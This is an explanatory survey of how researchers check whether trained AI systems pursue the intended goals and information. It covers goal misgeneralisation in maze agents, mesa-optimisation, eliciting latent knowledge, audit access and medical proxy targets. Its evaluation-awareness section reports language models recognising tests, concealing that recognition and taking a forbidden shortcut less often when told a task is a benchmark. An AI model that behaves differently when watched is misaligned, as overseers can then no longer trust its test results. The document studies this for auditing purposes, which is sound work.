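# Verifying that a trained system's goals and information match what was intended

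## Why a trained system's goals and information can differ from what was intended

Verifying a trained AI system means finding out what goal it pursues and what information it relies on, and comparing both with what its designers wanted. This is necessary because developers do not write the system's behaviour by hand. They choose a training objective, such as reward or prediction accuracy, and let a learning algorithm search for a system that scores well on it.

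In a neural network, the search runs over parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the score, calculates which small change to each parameter would have raised it, makes those changes and repeats. The designers' intention affects this process only through the examples and the score, so the algorithm keeps a parameter setting that scores well whether the reason is good or bad. When several settings score equally well, the network's architecture, its starting values and the details of the algorithm determine which one training produces. Developers then test the result on examples they held back, but those usually come from the same source as the training examples, so settings that scored equally well in training tend to do so again in the test.

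### Three mismatches

Sometimes the designers wrote the wrong objective. A hospital that wants to find the patients most in need of care might train a model to predict their bills. More training would not fix this, because even a perfect predictor of bills would overlook a very sick person who spends little.

In other cases the objective was right, but the system learned another goal that scored equally well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a study of agents trained in mazes, describes it as competent pursuit of the wrong objective on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the system met in training. For example, an agent in a new maze might walk efficiently to the wrong object because it has kept its skill but learned a different goal. This differs from ordinary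 failure, in which the agent loses its skill and blunders into walls.

In the remaining kind of mismatch, a system has the intended goal but relies on unintended information. For example, a model trained to predict disease from chest X-rays might do so partly from the marks of a particular scanner, because the sickest patients happened to be in the ward that used it. Those marks stop being useful when the hospital replaces the scanner.

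A wrong goal and an unintended clue can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a system that seeks red things and one that uses redness to find doors may behave the same way. Designers can find a wrong objective by rereading what they wrote, but finding a wrong goal or an unintended clue requires looking at the trained system.

### Two reward functions with the same score

A reward function assigns each situation or output a number for how good it is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If each object has two features, *d* (1 for a door, 0 otherwise) and *r* (1 if red, 0 otherwise), the reward for reaching it can be written as *w₁d + w₂r*. The designers intend the weights (1, 0), which reward reaching doors, whereas the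 weights (0, 1) reward reaching red objects.

| Object | *d* | *r* | Reward for doors (1, 0) | Reward for redness (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey crate (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crate (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent reaches the red door in 980 of 1,000 training mazes. It averages 0.98 whether it scores 1 for reaching the door, as the designers intended, or 1 for reaching something red. It will average about the same under both rules in any number of new mazes with red doors. The scores differ in a maze with a blue door and a red crate, where an agent that has learned to seek red things goes to the crate and earns 0 under the designers' rule.

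Any pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), gives identical scores throughout training, so there are many more than two candidates. Someone who watches the agent without seeing its rewards can rule out even fewer, because every pair with a positive sum makes the red door the best place to go. Many different reward functions therefore explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the basic obstacle to inferring what a language model is optimising for.

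Better data can resolve the ambiguity. A single training maze in which a blue door gives a reward of 1 shows that *w₁* = 1 and therefore *w₂* = 0. But if every door also has a brass handle and nothing else does, the data don't determine the weight on a third feature, the handle, and the ambiguity returns. Designers can miss cases like this because they can only vary the features they thought of.

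Training data may not determine which goal a system acquires, even when the data shows which outcome is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward given when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward is for the light rather than the button press. But an agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values the light would both press it as often as they can, so training, which selects agents by their behavior, would not favor either one.

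### Learned optimisation

So far "goal" has meant whatever best explains a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when a trained network has a goal in a stronger sense. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is no optimiser, because the search that produced its shape went on in the head of the person who designed it. A network that learned to plan would be one. The training algorithm is then the "base optimiser", with a "base objective", and the network is a "mesa-optimiser" (from the Greek for "below"), with a "mesa-objective" of its own. In their notation training picks the parameters *θ* like this:

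*θ\** = argmax over *θ* of E[*O*_base(*π_θ*)], where *π_θ* = argmax over *π* of E[*O*_mesa(*π* | *θ*)]

The first expression describes training, which evaluates the network's policy *π_θ*, its way of acting, by the base objective. The second describes the network choosing that policy to maximise the mesa-objective. Training never scores the mesa-objective directly and can influence it only through the behaviour that objective produces. Once training ends, the network acts on the mesa-objective alone.

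The paper divides aligning such a system into two problems. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a home with potted plants, it may find that the soil is a richer source of dust.

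How well this picture fits today's networks is an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioural objective", the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, though it may be as uninformative as "behave like a bottle cap". The learned objective, meaning the goal that best explains what a trained system does inside and outside its training conditions, is behavioural in this sense, so an auditor can look for it without first proving that the network contains a search.

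### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that the same ambiguity applies to information. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure uses the predictor to evaluate many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

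Many of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as reassuring. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way have represented the tampering. Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the predictor has but its visible output leaves out. Extra cameras would help, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could probably defeat those too, according to the paper.

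They therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" answers based on the predictor's own picture of the situation. The "human simulator" works out and reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

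On easy cases people believe what is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss (the error that training pushes down). If people label 1,000 easy cases correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 labels. If people instead mislabel ten of them in a way that depends on what they could see, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still matches 1,000, while the direct translator matches 990. Training would then favour the simulator. The reporters give different answers in the case that matters, when the diamond is gone but the footage looks fine.

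*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that grading a system's behaviour cannot by itself guarantee that training produces an honest system. Even if the people or tools that grade the answers make no mistakes in training, the result may be a system that simulates the grader instead of an honest one. This can happen when the grader would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method has no preference among systems that are equally capable in training. If the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system simulates the grader. The theorem does not show that dishonest systems are likely, and it leaves open methods that examine a system's internals, which the paper suggests as a source of feedback.

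### What an auditor can see

An audit is a structured investigation of what a trained system is pursuing or relying on, and what it can find depends on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the main kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor alter the system and inspect its parameters and activations, which are the lists of numbers a network computes internally at each point while it processes an input. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the system, such as its documentation, code and training data.

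*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access usually leaves out training data. For the maze agent, that data would be the most useful thing to have. A black-box auditor has to think of trying a blue door, and a white-box auditor can look for an internal signal that responds to redness but might not recognise it. Someone with the training mazes can see within minutes that every door was red. They still wouldn't know which goal the agent learned, but they would know to test it with a door of another colour.

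Outside auditors seldom get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also describe limits on time, noting that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

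Black-box testing records what a system actually does, regardless of what anyone believes about how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives this as a reason to make such testing the minimum. The argument assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

### Evaluation awareness

Language models can weaken that assumption, because they can often recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave twelve models a mix of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest one tested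 scored highest, and the companies have released stronger models since.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the rate in opposite directions.

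A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found an effect that would make a model look better in tests than it is in use. On one task designed to tempt it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task. Its result may also fit what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. Together, the two studies suggest that test results can err in either direction, which makes them hard to correct with a simple safety margin.

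Reading a model's output for signs that it suspects a test catches only some cases of evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activations of six openly available models. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations as a detector, separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. A judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The probe's reading on a given prompt hardly predicted what the model wrote.

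### Four kinds of approximation

Nobody can check a large network against a complete statement of what people want, because the network is too big to follow number by number and no such statement exists. Every practical check therefore substitutes something simpler for either the network or the statement.

Hubinger and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent its training objective exactly, in which case even the best result of training is only approximately aligned. How closely its goal matches the intended one depends on which situations are considered. If one maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red crate, a system that seeks red things with perfect skill averages 0.99 by the designers' rule across all the mazes, but scores 0 in each of those with a blue door and a red crate.

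An auditor can also study a simple stand-in for the system. One kind is a surrogate model, a small model fitted to imitate the large one so that people can read it. Another is a simple formula for the system's goal, like the weighted sum of text features that Bou and colleagues use as a reward function. People can inspect a stand-in completely, but their findings apply to the original only to the extent that the stand-in imitates it accurately. Even a stand-in that matches the system's outputs may compute them differently.

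A lossy description of a system's internal state is derived from the system itself but omits most of its detail. Heidari and colleagues' probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, and a summary in English would also lose detail. Any such description should be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the system computes, rather than by how plausible it sounds.

A bound with a stated error limits how wrong a system can be without describing the system. If a maze agent succeeds in all of 3,000 randomly drawn mazes, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that future mazes come from the same source. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. Both guarantees apply only to inputs from that source or set, and only to the property that someone wrote down.

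A system may have a close enough goal without anyone being able to tell. The other three approximations are ways of finding out. How much error is acceptable in any of them depends on what people will do with the answer. An average is enough for choosing between two maze agents when a wrong turn wastes a few seconds. It is poor support for giving a system control of the vault, where a single rare failure loses the diamond and the footage may never show it. The question is therefore which of these approximations can support trust in a trained system, and for which decisions.

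## Maze agents that kept pursuing goals from earlier training

Mazes and simple video games are convenient for studying learned goals because researchers can build whatever test they like and watch where the agent goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used them for the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player passes enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this agent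 to explain the problem.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

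Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path to tell whether it had pursued a wrong goal or simply failed. Either the agent was seeking some reward, or it was following a fixed routine with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of reward-seeking for an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in larger environments because there are too many possible rewards.

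When the researchers moved the coin, the agent's behaviour fitted two wrong goals, "go right" and "go to the end wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right". But the network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so an auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

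Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They define a system as misgeneralising if it could achieve the intended goal in a new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. One of their cases was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

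In another case, an agent collected apples and used shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Shah and colleagues acknowledge designing many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They also note that the concept doesn't predict which of the possible goals a system will learn.

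### Measuring the preferences of 298 agents

Brown and Young tried to make that prediction from an agent's training history. Their agents were neural networks with 4.8 million parameters that took an image of an 8 by 8 maze as input. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended after 200 steps.

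Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, producing 96 agents trained in two stages. They trained further agents with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for each pair and counted how often it reached each object first, or reached neither. An agent "prefers" the object it reaches first more often.

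They summarised the results with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Every object gets a score *V* for each agent, and the predicted chance that the agent picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means a 76% chance. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding those in which the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

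This means most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking, although nothing in training required them to. Someone who had tested an agent on some of the pairs could usually predict its choices on the others. But each object appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting, so the figure doesn't measure prediction for objects the agent had never faced. It also doesn't show that the ranking is a good one, since the choices of an agent that consistently goes to the wrong object would fit a ranking just as well.

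### Which goals persisted

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects sharing a feature to see which features drove the rankings. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross shape mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black. The same kind of training can therefore teach an agent to seek a shape or a colour, depending on which the network learns more easily.

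An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Across agents trained in two stages without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents never trained on them.

When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek a different red object valued red more after training on red crosses, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, the order had no strong effect.

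### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of training that they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the whole network, it follows ten numbers, *w*, as they change over the course of training. An object is a list *φ* of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *S*, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects another. The predicted chance of reaching an object when it is alone in the maze is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to e^(*v*₁), e^(*v*₂) and 1.

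The method then works as follows:

1. Start with the same initial value for all ten numbers in *w*.
2. For the first training stage, adjust *w* in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases *J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*). Here *p* is the chance of reaching the goal, and *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is a measure of uncertainty. The constant *τ* controls how far the simulated agent stays from perfect reliability.
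3. If there is a second stage, repeat the process with the new goal, starting from the *w* that the first stage produced.
4. Use the final *w* to predict the agent's choices in all 276 test environments.
5. Compare the predictions with the real choices, adjust *S*, *τ* and the initial value to reduce the error, and repeat.

The last step fits 57 constants shared by all 298 agents. The method can then predict an agent's choices from a description of its training alone.

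Without distractors, *J* stops rising when the goal's value reaches 1/*τ*. If a stage begins at *w*₀ and runs to that point, it ends at

*w* = *w*₀ + [(1/*τ* − *φ* · *Sw*₀) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] *S*ᵀ*φ*

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of the target. Training closes this gap by changing *w* only in the direction *S*ᵀ*φ*, which projects *w* onto the set of points where the goal has the target value.

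We can see how this produces the patterns above in a simplified case where all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, every value starts at 0, and the target is 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

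In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, the agent has already learned to value red, so a red cross is worth 1 when the second stage begins. Training adds the missing 1, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing a red diamond, the older goal, at 2.5 and a red cross, the more recent goal, at 2. If it picks one of the two, it picks the red diamond 62% of the time.

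Brown and Young measured the error of the full method by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. They compared it with versions that either ignored the order of the stages or used only the last stage.

| Predictor | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
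| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

Clearly, knowing the earlier stage helps. The error was almost the same (0.153) when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, so the method had not simply memorised the agents. The second column is a harder test because the method had to predict the effect of a second stage without having seen one.

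Taking order into account added little, however, even though order mattered a great deal for some agents. Excluding runs that reached neither object, the method was right about which of the two an agent preferred for 79% of pairs, compared with 72% when using only the last stage. An auditor who relied on the method would therefore get about one in five clear preferences wrong, even in a world where the researchers had chosen every feature.

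The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which would be false for an agent that sought crosses only when they were red. Brown and Young used the same network design and training algorithm for all the agents and trained each from a single random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training.

### Training against the worst case

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of training objective affects the risk that an agent learns the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the intended one. If the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the wrong goal is to reach the corner where it usually sits, a maze with the cheese in that corner is not distinguishing, but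 a maze with the cheese elsewhere usually is.

Standard training maximises expected reward, the average over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a fraction *α* of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within *ε* of the best possible average. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most *α*. If *α* ≤ *ε*, training can stop with such an agent. If a fraction *β* of the levels in use are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than *C* in each, its average loss in use is more than *βC*. With *α* = 0.01, *ε* = 0.02, *β* = 1 and *C* = 0.9, an agent within 0.01 of the best possible average in training loses more than 0.9 in use.

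This result shows only that training can produce the wrong goal, not how often it will. The same is true of a related result that Friedl and colleagues prove for goals that can't be distinguished during training.

The alternative objective uses regret, the difference between an agent's reward and the best reward possible in the same levels:

*G*(*π*; *Λ*) = max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′; *Λ*) − *V*(*π*; *Λ*)

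Here *V* is the average reward of a policy *π* over a mix of levels *Λ*. Minimax expected regret chooses the policy with the smallest regret under its worst mix. In effect, an adversary keeps looking for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it to places the agent won't reach.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest possible also earns within *ε* of the best possible reward in use. A policy that observes the whole level can in principle have zero regret everywhere, so such a policy has a worst-case regret of at most *ε*. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels met in use, so regret there can't exceed the worst case. Looking for levels with the lowest reward would not give the same guarantee, because the adversary might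 choose levels where no agent could do well.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them. If no available maze separates doors from their brass handles, the adversary can't expose an agent that seeks handles.

The researchers tested both approaches in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved their agent, so there is no single safe percentage.

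The regret-based methods stored levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them more often. In the corner world, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to make new ones, was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. However, a separate algorithm helped it by calculating the best possible reward for each level.

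Without that help, the method estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had achieved there. In the chest world, an agent rarely did well in a distinguishing level by chance, so the method underestimated regret where it was large and did worse than standard training. The difficulty is general. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. An auditor could run a similar search for high-regret situations on a finished system, but would need some other way to know what good performance looks like.

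### Using a large model's training history

Large language models also train in stages, starting with pretraining on vast amounts of text and ending with post-training, which teaches them to behave as assistants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that the effects of pretraining can persist after post-training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's data, and then gave all the models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model trained without them.

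However, an auditor who assumed that the effects of earlier training simply persist would have been wrong about another model from Tice and colleagues. That model was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, but after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

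In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that a small part of the training data can outweigh a large one. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about following a charter when assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

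This result and the persistence in the mazes may have the same explanation, though they seem at odds. A maze agent whose second stage contained only the new goal was never penalized for valuing the old one, whereas the 164 examples directly contradicted the charter. An auditor with the training data should therefore look for examples in which the candidate goals conflict, even if they are rare, and not judge only by the amount of data for each goal. The training method also matters. In a different model, Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

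Working backwards from a behaviour to the training that caused it is harder. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", using a few examples and then bonus rewards early in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal then tested methods for finding the responsible episodes by comparing gradients, the parameter changes each episode would produce. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well as or better than the best targeted method. Results for individual responses varied between runs.

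The behaviour also varied with the random seed. Three models trained with identical settings but different seeds produced the planted word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. Even a complete description of the training may therefore leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. The maze study could not measure how much, because it used one seed per agent.

For a large model, then, the training history is most useful as a guide to what to test, because it can show which goals earlier stages rewarded and whether later stages penalised them. But nobody has a list of a language model's possible goals comparable to the 24 objects in the mazes. An auditor also can't take a language model's choices in a test at face value, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Brown and Young's agents had no way of doing so.

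## Medical models that learned the wrong target or used unintended clues

Researchers who want to find out what a medical model has learned have to work with records of the care that patients received. They can't withhold treatment as a test, the way they can move the cheese in a maze to find out what an agent is seeking. The records often lack the quantity that doctors care about, so developers train the model on a proxy target, a measurable substitute such as cost. The records also contain shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

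### A risk model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models were trained to predict whether a patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of features.

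The project also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But an asthmatic patient sent home because of the model's prediction would have been in much greater danger.

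The model had learned the risk given the usual care, but doctors needed to know the risk before deciding on care. Tests on held-out patients could not reveal the difference because hospitals had treated those patients the same way.

The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule from the same data, though nobody found the rule inside it. They knew several ways to fix that problem, but not what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant patients might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

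Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more accurate model that people could still read:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient died, each *x* is a feature such as age, and *g* converts the probability of death to a scale on which contributions can be added. Each *f* is a graph showing how one feature, or a pair of features, raises or lowers the predicted risk. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data.

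The asthma graph showed the old pattern, in which asthma appeared to lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain.

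This discovery required the training data, a readable model and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. It revealed patterns in the data, and the researchers had to assume that a different model trained on the same data had also learned them.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial product that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from past insurance claims, and race was not an input. In the health system they studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

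The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Comparing costs revealed little sign of a problem, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

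This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, and to mistrust and bias in patients' dealings with doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. These simulated swaps, which did not involve repairing the algorithm, raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

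They also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

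Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, along with patients' later health records, and didn't need to see how the algorithm worked internally. The health records were essential because an auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found the algorithm roughly fair.

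### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

In the next case, the target was reasonable, but the model could predict it in an unintended way. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to predict diagnoses taken from radiologists' reports. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

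A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUROC of 0.931 for pneumonia in new patients from those two sites, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The difference in pneumonia rates between the training sites had inflated the first figure. Reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of NIH scans, so ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gives an AUROC of 0.861. On scans from one site alone, the network's AUROC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

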